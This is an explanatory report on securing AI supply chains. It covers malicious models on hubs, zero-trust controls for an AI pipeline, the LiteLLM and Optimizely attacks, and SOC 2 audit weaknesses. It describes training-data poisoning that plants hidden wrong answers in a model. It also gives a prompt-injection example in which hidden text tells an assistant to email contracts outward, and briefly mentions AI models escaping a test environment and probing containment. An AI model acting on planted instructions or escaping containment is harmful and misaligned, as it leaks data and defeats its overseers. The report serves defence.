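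The new tool scanned 145,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the Hugging Face models in the sample. Four existing scanners caught 29%, 56%, 80% and 93% of the 41. PickleScan, which caught 56%, is part of Hugging Face's own checks. One of the malicious models gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it. It had been public for three days and downloaded 108 times before the new tool detected it.

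Those percentages favor the new tool, because the 41 models are the ones it found itself, so any it missed aren't counted. Ali and Case acknowledge that it can't catch a payload that does nothing during the test. The test is fairly quick. At the median of 12.3 seconds a model, one machine could screen about 7,000 a day. A hub could manage that workload, and testing each model once there would save every customer from having to do it.

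### Poisoned behaviour

Suppose somebody at the labelling firm, or an intruder there, adds a few dozen false answers to the chatbot's training examples. After fine-tuning, the chatbot gives the wrong notice period for contracts with one supplier but is otherwise accurate. The adapter's hash matches, the company's own signature is valid, an attestation accurately records the training run, and the inventory names the right dataset. A scan finds nothing, because the harm lies in the weights, which are ordinary numbers, and nobody can tell by inspecting them which ones carry the false answers.

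Contaminating a tiny share of the training data may be enough to plant hidden behaviour in a model. Cesarano and Monperrus cite an experiment in which 0.01% did so, and other work showing that a maliciously trained model can pass the standard tests. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) likewise found that their altered models behaved normally on ordinary inputs and passed every automated scan on the largest hub.

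The company can write its own questions to test the adapter before release. This will find faults that appear in ordinary use, but it will probably miss a fault that appears only for one supplier's contracts unless a tester happens to ask about those contracts. Checking a sample of the labelling firm's answers against the original documents is a better use of time here, because the false answers are still readable text at that stage.

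In an earlier study that shares its title with the Plexal report, *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), the Adelaide researchers read 753 developer discussions sampled from 312,868 about security on GitHub and Hugging Face. They identified 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution. Software problems usually had a fix, such as a safer version, but problems with models and data often had no concrete fix.

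### Four gaps

Cesarano and Monperrus trace these difficulties to four properties that ordinary software can have and AI systems mostly lack.

*Verifiability* means that anybody can independently establish that an artefact is what its producer claims. With a reproducible build, a second party repeats the work and compares hashes. This doesn't work for training, because small differences in how processors schedule and round calculations build up over millions of steps, so two honest runs of the same procedure give different weights. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove tampering, and a compromised training cluster will still issue attestations for a poisoned model. The most practical suggestion is to split the pipeline. Preparing data and converting file formats do give repeatable results, so others could check those steps by hash and would have to trust only the training step.

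*Versioning* lets an operator fix a whole system to a known set of parts that work together, and return to it later. Package managers do this for code. But an adapter fits only one base model, and an index of passages fits only the embedding model that produced it, and no installer checks for this. If the chatbot company updates the embedding model and forgets to rebuild the index, the chatbot keeps running but finds worse passages. The provider of a model behind an API may also change the model itself. Cesarano and Monperrus cite tests in which the accuracy of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, fell within three months from 84% to 51% at identifying prime numbers. Some providers offer dated versions, which operators can keep using until the provider withdraws them.

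*Observability* means that people can use the system's own records to detect a change in behaviour and find its cause. Suppose that within two weeks the chatbot's staff re-index the documents, tighten the answer filter and edit the standing instructions, and answers then get worse. The dashboards show normal speed and no errors. To find the cause, the company would need a record of which version of each part produced each answer, and Cesarano and Monperrus write that mainstream serving software does not keep one.

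The last gap is in *traceability*, the ability to list everything that went into an artefact and everything that others made from it. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion images with captions. They recommended withdrawing models trained on it where possible, but nobody could list those models because nothing linked them to the dataset. Inventories describe single artefacts and aren't yet linked to one another, and suppliers have commercial and legal reasons to keep their training data private.

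Cesarano and Monperrus identified the four gaps through analysis and have not measured how often each one causes harm. The Adelaide figures support at least the last gap, because the researchers could trace fine-tuned models only through tags that uploaders chose to add.

### What two people can manage

For a two-person supplier such as the gateway start-up, the easiest checks are also the most automatic. A lock file takes one command to create and some attention at each update. Signing a model takes one more command. Trusted publishing is a setting on the registry and in the build service. Once it is on, each release comes with attestations automatically, and there is no long-lived key to lose. Common tools can generate a software inventory during the build. A model inventory takes longer because someone has to record where the training data came from, but a small team can do this in minutes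 if it does so at the time.

Work that needs judgement takes far more effort. Adventures in Nodeland, a blog on JavaScript development, argues that the most popular 0.1% of packages should require a second maintainer to approve each release, though it admits that this might seem impossible for solo maintainers. In a two-person firm, an urgent fix would have to wait whenever either person was unavailable. PyPI recommends a weaker version that works even for one person, in which the build stops before publishing until somebody approves the release from their GitHub account. This protects against a stolen publishing credential, but not against someone who has taken over the approver's account.

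A registry can take over much of the routine work because it already handles every file. PyPI has required two-factor authentication from publishers since the start of 2024. Registries can also compute hashes, sign what they host, scan uploads and quarantine bad releases, and a hub could run the kind of test that Ali and Case built. A registry needs to set up each of these measures only once to protect all its small suppliers.

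A registry's signature shows that a file has not changed since the registry signed it, which helps detect tampering with a copy along the way. Customers can easily miss that the registry will also sign an altered gateway if a thief uploads it with the start-up's credentials. Only the start-up knows which releases it meant to publish, so one of its two people should get and read a message about each new release.

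## Zero trust: what it means and how it applies to an AI pipeline

A component can pass every check on arrival and still do harm, as TanStack's releases did even though they had valid provenance. The damage then depends on what the component can reach. *Zero trust* is meant to limit that reach by checking every request and granting only the access it needs. No user, device or program gets access just because of its location or owner.

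### From the perimeter to the single request

Organisations used to protect their computers mainly with a perimeter, a ring of firewalls around the internal network. Anyone inside could usually reach far more than they needed, so an attacker with one stolen laptop could move from machine to machine, which security engineers call lateral movement. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs, publicly argued for relying less on the perimeter.

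*Zero Trust Architecture* (Gambo and Almulhem, 2025), a review of ten years of research, credits John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, with formally introducing zero trust. Kindervag and colleagues argued in 2010 that an organisation should secure access to every resource wherever the user is, strictly enforce least privilege, and inspect and log all traffic. Google put similar ideas into practice with BeyondCorp, an internal system that checks both the person and the device so that employees can work from any network without a virtual private network.

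The usual definition comes from Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They describe zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each request, on a network that the organisation assumes an attacker has already entered. They list seven tenets:

1. Every data source and computing service is a resource to protect.
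2. The organisation secures all communication, including traffic inside its own network.
3. It grants access to one resource at a time, for one session, with the least privilege the task needs.
4. Its policy takes account of current facts, such as who is asking, from which device, with which software and at what time.
5. It monitors the security of all the devices and programs it owns or works with.
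6. It checks identity and permission before allowing access, and keeps checking during the session.
7. It collects information about its systems, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve the rules.

Rose and colleagues call these an ideal, and accept that an organisation may not achieve all of them in full.

In their design, three components handle a request. Suppose the chatbot's retrieval program needs passages from the contracts index to answer an employee in purchasing. The request stops at a *policy enforcement point*, a program in front of the index. The *policy engine* applies the company's rules, checking whether the request really comes from the retrieval program, whether that program's server is up to date, and whether purchasing staff may read contracts. It approves or refuses the request and logs the decision. If the request is approved, the *policy administrator* issues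 a credential for that session and tells the enforcement point to open the connection. If the engine later withdraws its approval, the administrator tells the enforcement point to close the connection.

The position of the enforcement point matters as much as its rules. Rose and colleagues compare a badly placed one to airport security, where everyone who has passed the checkpoint mingles in the departure area and is trusted. They call such an area an implicit trust zone. If the chatbot company checks requests only at the entrance to its cloud account, the whole account is an implicit trust zone, and a malicious package in any program there can try to access every database. A check in front of each database shrinks the zone to that database.

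### What the name gets wrong

A zero-trust system still grants access constantly, and it relies heavily on the components that decide who gets it. Rose and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls the policy administrator could open resources to anyone, and that an outage there could stop a whole organisation from working. Many organisations rent these components as a cloud service, which makes the provider another supplier, with unusually wide power. Rose and colleagues advise organisations to weigh the provider's security, its own supply chain and the cost of leaving it before signing up.

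A company cannot buy zero trust as a product, although many vendors use the term in their advertising. For *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, NIST worked with 24 technology companies to build 19 example systems in a laboratory. Many products in the early systems did not connect to one another as supplied. Two of those systems checked the person and the device making a request but not the machine that held the data. Larger designs often had several policy engines that did not share information, so one might detect that a laptop was missing security updates while another kept approving its requests.

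Zero trust also differs from a stronger perimeter. A better firewall would not have helped Vercel, because the attacker used an employee's working account. Firewalls are still useful, and Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run perimeter defences alongside zero trust.

### Access, code and the supplier's own systems

People who recommend zero trust for suppliers may mean limiting a supplier's access, containing a supplier's code, or requiring suppliers to run zero trust themselves. These differ in difficulty and in who has to do the work.

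A customer can limit a supplier's access when the supplier has its own account or token. For example, the labelling firm's staff might open documents in the chatbot company's storage instead of receiving copies. Their requests arrive under the firm's identity, so a rule can allow this month's 1,000 documents and refuse everything else. Rose and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one organisation opens a project database to another's employees. The first organisation could create a special account for each person, but these quickly become difficult to manage, so they prefer a shared identity system that lets people sign in through their own employer. An employee who leaves the labelling firm would then lose access when the firm closes the account, even if nobody tells the chatbot company.

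Containing code is harder, because installed code normally has no identity of its own. When the document splitter opens a file, the request comes from the chatbot's account, and a policy engine would approve it because the chatbot may read that file. Every library inside a program therefore has all the program's access. To contain a library, the company has to run it as a separate program with its own, smaller set of permissions. The PDF library is a good candidate because it can take in a PDF and return text from a container with no network connection or credentials. A malicious version could still return the wrong text, but it could not steal a cloud key or send a contract to anyone.

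A customer can require suppliers to adopt zero trust in their own systems, which the customer doesn't control. This is the only one of the uses that would help protect data a supplier already holds, such as the data Mercor held. But NIST describes zero trust as a set of concepts and principles, not a technical specification that an organisation can comply with. A contract that just says "the supplier shall implement zero trust" therefore gives an auditor little to test. It is more useful to ask about a specific control, such as whether the tools that scan the supplier's code can also read its publishing keys, as they could at LiteLLM before March 2026.

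### The case for limiting access first

The main argument for zero trust towards small vendors is that a customer should limit its suppliers' access before it spends much on verifying them. The customer cannot verify every supplier, but it controls what each one can access, and the harm a compromised supplier can do depends on that access.

Limiting a supplier's access can reduce expected losses more than choosing a safer supplier. In the invented gateway example, the supplier has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $20 million loss, an expected loss of $200,000 a year. Verification that leads the customer to a supplier with half the risk cuts this to $100,000. If the customer instead moves its database passwords and cloud keys out of the gateway's reach, so that a compromise costs $5 million, the expected loss is $50,000. Doing both cuts it to $25,000.

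Limiting access is also a more reliable way to reduce losses. Nobody knows the true chance of a compromise, but the limit removes three quarters of the loss whatever that chance is. Verification helps only as far as a good result predicts a lower risk. Limits also take less work when there are many packages. A build job that installs 345 packages needs one set of limits, whereas vetting means checking all 345 and rechecking them as they change.

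The premise about verification is the strongest of the three. Verifying only the few suppliers that matter, such as the gateway, would probably not be enough, because customers seldom get to see a supplier's build system, and the weak point in LiteLLM's case was a scanner from yet another supplier. Those checks would still be worth doing, since a careful reviewer might have noticed that LiteLLM ran all its build steps in one environment.

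Limiting access can reduce the harm from theft or sabotage, but a poisoned adapter with no credentials or network connection can still give an employee the wrong notice period for a contract. Access limits help with wrong answers only by restricting what the chatbot can do with them. They also don't protect data that a supplier already holds.

The third premise, that the customer sets the access, is the weakest. Code runs with the full authority of its host unless someone restricts it. Employees also grant access, as happened at Vercel. Some tools need broad access: a security scanner has to read all the code, and a gateway needs the model keys to route requests. But these tools rarely need everything they get. Trivy had access to LiteLLM's publishing keys, which it didn't need to scan code, and a gateway doesn't need the password to the personnel database.

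Zero trust also takes skill. Its principles suit organisations of any size, and NIST lists the perception that it is only for large organisations and requires significant investment as an obstacle to adoption. But NIST's guide is written for readers who already have security knowledge and can deploy the components. The guide also lists missing foundations as an obstacle, such as an inventory of what needs protection and a clear record of who does which job. Many firms lack these, and most British businesses have not assessed their cyber risks.

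A five-person company will not run its own policy engine, but it can turn on controls in services it already rents, such as a separate identity for each program in its cloud account or short-lived credentials in its build service. The difficult part is finding out what access each program needs, because limits that are too tight break the product, and the usual quick fix is to grant every program full access.

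The zero-trust argument works well for suppliers that hold access and, with more effort, for suppliers of code. For data and the behaviour of models, the company has to depend more on checking the data before use and choosing suppliers carefully.

### Controls along the pipeline

The chatbot's pipeline offers a place for a limit at each step, starting with whatever comes in from outside.

Downloaded models, datasets and packages go first into a quarantine store that no other system can read. A machine without credentials or internet access opens them there, scans them, converts old model formats and runs tests. If they pass, a small program copies them to an internal store that only it can write to. Training jobs and builds fetch from the internal store and have no route to the public registries. A package that runs malicious code on installation therefore runs it first on a machine with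 no credentials to steal. Quarantine will miss code set to run at a later date and false answers in a dataset that looks normal.

*Training.* The fine-tuning job can read only one base model and one dataset, and can write to only one output folder. It has no internet connection, and its credential expires when the job ends. A malicious training library could still spoil the adapter or try to hide pieces of the training data in it, but it could not send the contracts to an outside server or open the other datasets in the same cloud account.

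*Build and test.* Each job starts on a fresh machine that the build service destroys afterwards, so no job can leave files for a later one. Attackers used such leftover files to get into TanStack's release process. Jobs that run code from outside hold no valuable credentials. The network allows outbound connections only to a short list of approved addresses, such as the internal store and the company's code host. After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff planned a similar separation for LiteLLM, with isolated environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. They also planned to delay upgrades to new package versions, and deleted about 6,000 old code branches that an attacker might have used.

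A separate job publishes the release. It installs nothing, and a person approves it before it starts. The job compares the finished file's hash with the one the build recorded, then publishes the file with a short-lived credential that works only for this job. It runs so little code that an attacker has few ways in, and a two-person firm can read all of it.

In live use, the chatbot and the gateway run under different identities. Only the gateway holds the keys to the models, and it may connect only to the model providers' addresses. The chatbot holds a token for the gateway, with a daily spending limit. When the chatbot searches the documents, it passes on the identity of the employee who asked, so the index returns only passages from files that employee may open. A common shortcut is to let one account read every document for everyone, but then any employee can extract information from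 the personnel files by asking the right question.

Limits on requests matter even after identity checks have passed. In a hypothetical case, an index holds 100,000 passages and a busy employee retrieves 200 a day. A cap of 1,000 a day would not affect the employee, but a thief using that employee's session would need 100 days to copy the whole index. The thief could still take 1,000 passages on the first day, and those may be the valuable ones.

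### Agents with limited authority

Under zero trust, an agent, meaning a model that can take actions through tools, needs an identity just as a person or a program does. Rose and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was still unresolved how software agents that manage security systems should prove their identity. They warned that an attacker could trick an agent into doing something the attacker had no permission to do, or steal its credentials and impersonate it. An agent may also face a weaker check than a person, such as a single API key where an employee would need a second proof of identity.

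A language model reads its instructions and the documents in front of it as one stream of text, so it may follow a command that somebody has planted in a document. This is called prompt injection. For example, a supplier's contract might contain an instruction, in white text on a white page, for the assistant to email the customer's other contracts to an outside address. A rule against this in the model's own instructions will work some of the time, but a rule in the connector, which is ordinary software outside the model, will block the email however the model responds.

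A sound design gives the agent its own identity and, for each task, only the permissions that the user has *and* the task needs. Suppose an employee can read, change and delete calendar entries and can send email. An agent asked to find a meeting time would receive permission to read the calendar and add one entry, for that session only. It could not send email even though the employee can. If the agent also reads outside documents, it is safer to block it from sending anything to outside addresses in the same session, because a command planted in a document needs the agent to have both abilities in order to steal data.

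Human approval is a reasonable check on irreversible actions, such as payments. It quickly becomes less effective as requests increase, because a person who approves fifty a day will soon stop reading them.

Containment is also less certain with capable agents than with ordinary malware. Malware usually tries the few routes its author thought of, but an agent can keep looking for a gap. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face first found a way out of their test environment. An agent's refused requests are a useful warning if somebody reads the log and can stop the agent.

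### The LiteLLM attack, replayed twice

The LiteLLM attack of March 2026 is a good test because its steps are well documented. The first table covers the publisher, where the altered Trivy scanner stole the key that the attackers used to upload the false releases. The effects below are judgements based on the published accounts, and attackers blocked by one control might have tried another route.

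| Control at LiteLLM | Effect on the attack | What LiteLLM or its users would still have lost |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy pinned by hash to a clean copy | Prevented | Nothing through Trivy |
| Scanner in its own environment, without publishing keys | Prevented the false releases | Anything the scanning job itself held, such as a token for reading code |
| Publishing credential that lasts minutes and works only in the release job | Prevented the later upload, if the scanner ran outside that job | Control of a release, if an intruder was inside the job itself, as at TanStack |
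| Outbound connections to approved addresses only | Probably prevented the theft of the keys | The keys, if the code sent them through an approved site such as GitHub |
| A person's approval inside the build system, with the old long-lived key still valid | None, because the attackers never used the build system to publish | Everything they lost in the real attack |
| An alert for any release that the build system did not make | Revealed it | Credentials of users who installed before the withdrawal |

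As the row on approval shows, requiring approval protects a release only if no credential outside the approved job can be used to publish one.

Detection alone would also have allowed thousands of downloads of the false releases. PyPI's count works out to about 780 a minute, so if an alert had led to their withdrawal within ten minutes, about 7,800 downloads would already have happened.

Suppose the chatbot company, as a customer, built a new container image without a lock file at 11:00 UTC on 24 March and put it into use the same morning. According to LiteLLM, the malicious code looked for cloud keys, database passwords, SSH keys (which give access to remote computers) and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers.

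| Control at the customer | Effect on the attack | What the customer would still have lost |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, with a wait of several days for new versions | Prevented | Nothing |
| Build job without live credentials | Limited the theft during the build | The build job's own tokens, and the live credentials once the image was in use |
| Gateway under its own identity, with only the keys it needs | Limited | The keys to every model account |
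| Outbound connections to approved addresses only | Prevented this theft, though the code still ran | Time spent rebuilding, and anything the code did inside the company's network |
| Cloud credentials that expire within an hour | Limited | Whatever a thief could copy in that hour, and any long-lived model keys |
| Spending limits on each model key | Limited | Usage up to the limit until somebody replaced the key |
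| Logs of outbound connections and credential use | Revealed it | Everything stolen before somebody read the logs |

Once the package was installed, the approved-address rule would have done the most to limit the damage, but only if the company had written it precisely. The attackers' address contained LiteLLM's name, so a rule that allowed any address with "litellm" in it would have let the keys out.

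A customer can avoid all the cleanup only by refusing the new release. LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as compromised, and a company can count those credentials in advance. If the gateway runs in a container that holds six model keys, the company has six keys to replace, but if it shares a server with the chatbot, the document index and deployment scripts, just listing the credentials may take days.

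Customers depend on the publisher's choices far more than the reverse. If LiteLLM had kept one scanner from accessing its keys, every customer would have avoided what the second table lists.

### Evidence that it works

Researchers have mostly described zero trust rather than measured its effect. Gambo and Almulhem reviewed work from 2016 to 2025 to find where organisations apply zero trust, what difficulties they meet, and which technologies support it, but not whether adopters suffer fewer or smaller breaches. They date the surge in publications to 2020 and link it to the pandemic's shift to remote work, government mandates and well-known attacks, which help explain the interest in zero trust but provide little evidence of its results.

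Adoption figures have the same limit. Gambo and Almulhem cite a Gartner survey in which more than half of companies worldwide had implemented a zero-trust strategy fully or in part. A company that checks devices when staff open their email could fairly answer "in part" even if its build system stores its publishing keys in a shared environment. They also cite a forecast that the market will grow from about $32 billion in 2023 to $133 billion by 2032, but that measures only spending.

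NIST's 19 laboratory systems are better evidence that the parts can work. The team used software that imitates attackers to test whether the controls responded as intended. But laboratory tests don't measure how often real attackers fail against companies that have configured their systems in a hurry. The project covered conventional office technology, such as laptops, servers and mobile devices, and left out industrial systems and connected appliances, so its findings apply to a build service or a training cluster only by analogy. When NIST announced the guide, it warned that switching to zero trust "requires a lot of changes".

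Comparing breach rates between organisations that have adopted zero trust and those that have not would not easily show whether it works. Adopters tend to have more money and more security staff, and staff who look for breaches find more of them. A fairer test would compare organisations that had different rules in place when the same attack reached them all at once. The compromise of Optimizely in November 2026 came close to this, although the rules concerned web browsers.

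Optimizely supplies a script that websites use to test different versions of their pages on visitors. On 16 November an attacker exploited a flaw in its signup process and added malicious code to customers' projects. Search Engine Journal's *Optimizely Says Attacker Used A Signup Flaw To Inject Malware* summarises an analysis by Scott Helme, founder of the security firm Report URI, who found the code in scripts belonging to 178 organisations, including the BBC and Zoom. The code replaced cryptocurrency addresses with the attacker's, copied payment card details that visitors typed, and tried to break into older iPhones and iPads. The infected scripts circulated for almost 19 hours.

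Websites can defend themselves with a *content security policy*, a set of rules they send to the visitor's browser with each page. One rule lists where scripts may come from, and another lists where the page may send data. The browser blocks anything not listed, which security engineers call default deny. Report URI compared the policies of 159 affected organisations with what the malicious code needed to work.

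| Policy on the organisation's site | Organisations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 68 | 43% |
| A policy that allowed both the code and the theft of data | 50 | 31% |
| A policy that allowed the code but blocked the theft of data | 17 | 11% |
| A policy that blocked the code | 24 | 15% |

The comparison is fair in an important respect. The attacker reached these sites through Optimizely, so a site's own policy did not affect whether the malicious code was sent to it. Report URI sells script-monitoring tools and has an interest in the lesson, but checking whether a policy permits a script leaves little room for judgment. The figures come from reading the policies, and nobody recorded what happened in each visitor's browser.

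Approving the supplier was no protection, because the first malicious code came from Optimizely's address, which its customers had to allow. The 24 successful policies listed only the hosts the site needed, so the browser blocked the second script that this code tried to load. Many of the other policies contained settings that undid the list. One lets an approved script load more scripts, and another lets a script run text as code. Optimizely's own help page included both in its recommended policies. A small vendor can do the same damage if its installation guide has customers grant a connector every permission because that is the quickest way to make the product work.

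The 17 organisations in the middle most closely match a LiteLLM customer with strict outbound rules. The malicious code ran on their pages but could not send card details or screenshots away. It could still swap the cryptocurrency addresses, because that happened inside the page and needed no connection to the attacker. In a pipeline, code that can't send anything out could still delete files or alter a model.

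Isolation helped even some sites with no policy. Where a payment company such as Stripe or Adyen supplied the card form in its own frame, the browser kept the script from reading it. This resembles running the PDF library in its own container, except that the frame isolates the valuable data rather than the untrusted code.

The analogy is imperfect. A content security policy protects visitors' browsers, whereas the chatbot company needs different tools to protect build machines and servers. A build job may also need many more outside connections than a web page, which makes its list of allowed connections harder to keep short. The recorded losses were small, too. Krebs on Security's *Attackers Used Optimizely to A/B Test Malware on Top Websites* (2026) reports about $7,500 in stolen cryptocurrency and an unknown number of stolen card records.

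The affected organisations were probably better prepared than most. According to Krebs on Security, Helme's daily scan finds content security policies on only about 10% of the top million websites, whereas 91 of the 159 affected organisations (57%) had one. But 50 of those 91 policies would have stopped nothing, and a survey asking only whether each organisation had a policy would have missed this.

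## Supplier oversight: questionnaires, certificates, audits and monitoring

Access limits don't protect the data a supplier already holds, so a customer also needs to know how well the supplier protects itself. *Supplier assurance* is the evidence a customer gathers about this. Its four common forms differ mainly in who produces the evidence.

| Form | Who produces the evidence | What the chatbot company might learn about its gateway maker | Main weakness |
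|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The supplier | The maker's answer that two people approve every release | Nobody checks the answer |
| Certificate or audit report | An auditor whom the supplier pays | Two people approved each release in a sample from last spring | It covers chosen controls and a past period |
| Outside monitoring | The customer or a ratings company | One of the maker's web servers runs old software | It covers only what faces the internet |
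| Testing | The customer, often with the supplier | The maker took two days to answer an emergency call | It takes staff time on both sides |

Ratings companies scan a firm's public servers and sell the result as a grade, similar to a credit rating. Testing includes exercises and access reviews. In an exercise, customer and supplier rehearse a breach. In an access review, the customer checks every account and permission the supplier holds, which reduces risk directly because the reviewer can cancel any the supplier no longer needs.

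Customers mostly stop at the first steps of supplier oversight. In the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey, about two thirds of organisations assessed their suppliers' security, about a third mapped their supply chain, and 27% simulated incidents or rehearsed recovery. Many respondents were heads of security, so the average firm probably does less than these figures suggest.

### SOC 2 and ISO 27001

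Business customers in the United States usually ask for a SOC 2 report, which a licensed accountancy firm writes under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The supplier describes its system and controls, and the accountants give an opinion on them. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, a report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

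In a *Type I* report, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed and in place on one date. In a *Type II* report, the auditor also judges whether they worked over a period, commonly between three months and a year.

Suppose the gateway maker's rule is that two people approve every release. A Type I auditor checks that the rule exists and that the build service enforces it on 30 June. A Type II auditor might take 25 of the 100 releases made since January and look for two approvals on each. If four of the 100 went out without approval, the chance that the sample contains none of them is

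(75 × 74 × 73 × 72) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97),

or about 31%. A single lapse would escape three times in four. An attacker needs only one bad release, so a clean Type II report is weaker evidence against a break-in than against general sloppiness.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, including how an organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls and assigns responsibility for them. An accredited body audits the organisation and issues a certificate, normally for three years with shorter checks in between. A careful buyer can learn more from a SOC 2 Type II report, which lists the auditor's tests and any failures, than from the brief ISO 27001 certificate.

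Neither document is much use to a buyer unless the auditor was independent, the audit covered the part the buyer relies on, the controls stayed in place afterwards, and someone at the buyer's company read the result. In 2026, the affair involving Delve, a young American company, raised doubts about whether each of these conditions was being met.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that prepares companies for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and similar audits, and advertised that it could do so in days. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that it had raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation. Demand for such services is strong. *While tech week talks AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes New York billboards from Scytale, another compliance company, with the message that AI start-ups lose deals because they lack a SOC 2 report. Scytale has a commercial interest in that message, but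 big customers do commonly ask for the report.

In December 2025 someone anonymously emailed a few hundred Delve customers to say that a spreadsheet with their audit reports had been open to the public. On 19 March 2026 someone at one of those customers, writing as DeepDelver, alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the company supplied made-up evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and sent nearly all its customers to two audit firms that signed without checking.

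The text of the leaked reports is the most concrete part of the case. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical wording, including the same grammatical errors, and all 259 Type II reports had word-for-word the same auditor conclusions, including a sentence with a missing word. Blasting News' *Delve si separa da Y Combinator* (2026) describes the reports as 99.8% identical, which looks like a misreading, since 99.8% is the share of reports with nearly identical wording (493 of 494).

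Delve denied the accusations the next day. It said that it does not conduct audits and had "never signed an audit report," as quoted by Infinity Compliance. It also said that independent licensed auditors issue every final report and that customers may bring their own auditor. It described the supposed evidence as standard templates and later attributed the leak to a targeted cyberattack.

Identical wording fits both accounts to some extent. Audit reports use a lot of stock language, and a shared template would carry its typing errors into every copy. The wording is weaker evidence if the documents were drafts, as Infinity Compliance says, because an auditor could still have rewritten them. The allegation that someone wrote conclusions before the observation period ended is more damaging, because an auditor can't honestly report how a control worked during months that haven't passed yet.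 That allegation is based on the leaked files and the anonymous author's reading of them.

The price DeepDelver reports is also suggestive. Delve first asked $15,000 for SOC 2, then offered SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test (an attempted break-in by hired testers) for $6,000. Even if the two audits cost nothing, that would leave $30 an hour for the testers. This is one customer's account, and a start-up may sell at a loss to win business.

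Some later events are undisputed. Delve offered its customers free repeat audits and penetration tests on 24 March. On 4 April, its chief operating officer confirmed that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, had parted with the company. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, apologised to customers and admitted that the company had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standards. None of this is a finding of fraud, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations, although WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a class action.

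### Whether the auditor was independent

The supplier chooses and pays the auditor and wants a clean report soon. The buyers who will rely on the report have no say. To address this, the AICPA requires auditors to be independent in fact and in appearance, which includes designing their own tests and reaching their own conclusions.

Delve's defence formally meets that rule, since outside accountants signed the reports. It meets the rule in substance if the accountants received the supplier's evidence in a standard layout and tested it themselves. If they received finished tests and conclusions, their signatures added nothing. The business relationship is also in dispute, as Accorp, one of the two audit firms DeepDelver names, has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the advisory firm Development Corporate.

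The accountancy profession checks auditors through peer review, in which one firm examines another's work. AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) sets the interval at three years. Under AICPA's rules, a new firm's first review is normally due 18 months after it enrols. Pearlman, in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*, warns that buyers take enrolment as a mark of quality when the firm may not have been reviewed yet. Pearlman works for Lema, which sells supplier-risk software.

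Peer reviewers could also miss copied reports, because a copied SOC 2 report can look complete and plausible until it is compared with another. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes AICPA's May 2026 change. When a firm's timetables look too short or there are other warning signs, reviewers should consider selecting several engagements, often about five, from different partners and comparing them with one another and with the previous year's. Work that uses identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for every client counts as "nonconforming", meaning it fails professional standards. AICPA also planned, from 1 June, to contact the reviewers of firms that do SOC 2 work.

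The article does not name Delve, and AICPA's concern began before the scandal, since the same journal had warned about "fast and easy" SOC reports in February. Pearlman reports that a separate AICPA notice about an unnamed compliance vendor promised action against any members found to have broken the rules. AICPA can discipline its members, but not a software company. A buyer can use the reviewers' method for free by comparing two suppliers' reports from the same auditor and looking for sections that should differ but don't.

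### What the audit covered, and when

LiteLLM, the gateway maker, had used Delve for its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications, and its website advertised both. Six days after the attack of 24 March, Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would recertify with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and look for independent auditors. The post doesn't mention Delve. According to Digital Today, Ishaan Jaffer, the chief technology officer, wrote on X that LiteLLM would choose the auditor itself.

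No published evidence shows that bad certificates let the attackers in, although the two stories broke within a week of each other. The attackers came through a compromised scanner. Even a thorough auditor might have passed LiteLLM, because a SOC 2 auditor tests the controls that the supplier describes, and the supplier need not have described how its build steps share an environment. SOC 2 criterion CC 9.2 covers how a supplier manages its own vendors, but it is unclear whether an auditor would have counted a free scanner as a vendor.

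An audit report's scope can also exclude more than a buyer expects. *The Delve Scandal*, a law-firm commentary on Mondaq, advises buyers to ask whether the report covers the services they depend on or carves them out. For example, if a gateway maker offers both a hosted service and a downloadable package, its report may cover only the hosted service. A customer who installs the package would then be relying on an audit that did not cover it.

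LiteLLM's new SOC 2 Type II report was ready on 8 September. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* says an independent auditor validated it, but doesn't name the auditor. On 21 October, attackers published another malicious LiteLLM release. This time it reached the official container images as well as PyPI, where it stayed for an hour and 44 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

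*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), which replaces the company's earlier updates, traces the attack to a leaked key rather than the software flaw suspected in the first reports. On 27 May, somebody put the master key for an experimental agent platform into a public code repository. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation.

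LiteLLM normally allowed a release only after approval from a special account tied to a physical device in its office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers release, because it was shipping more often than usual. The attacker held tokens for two engineers and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway, though that would have been easier to detect.

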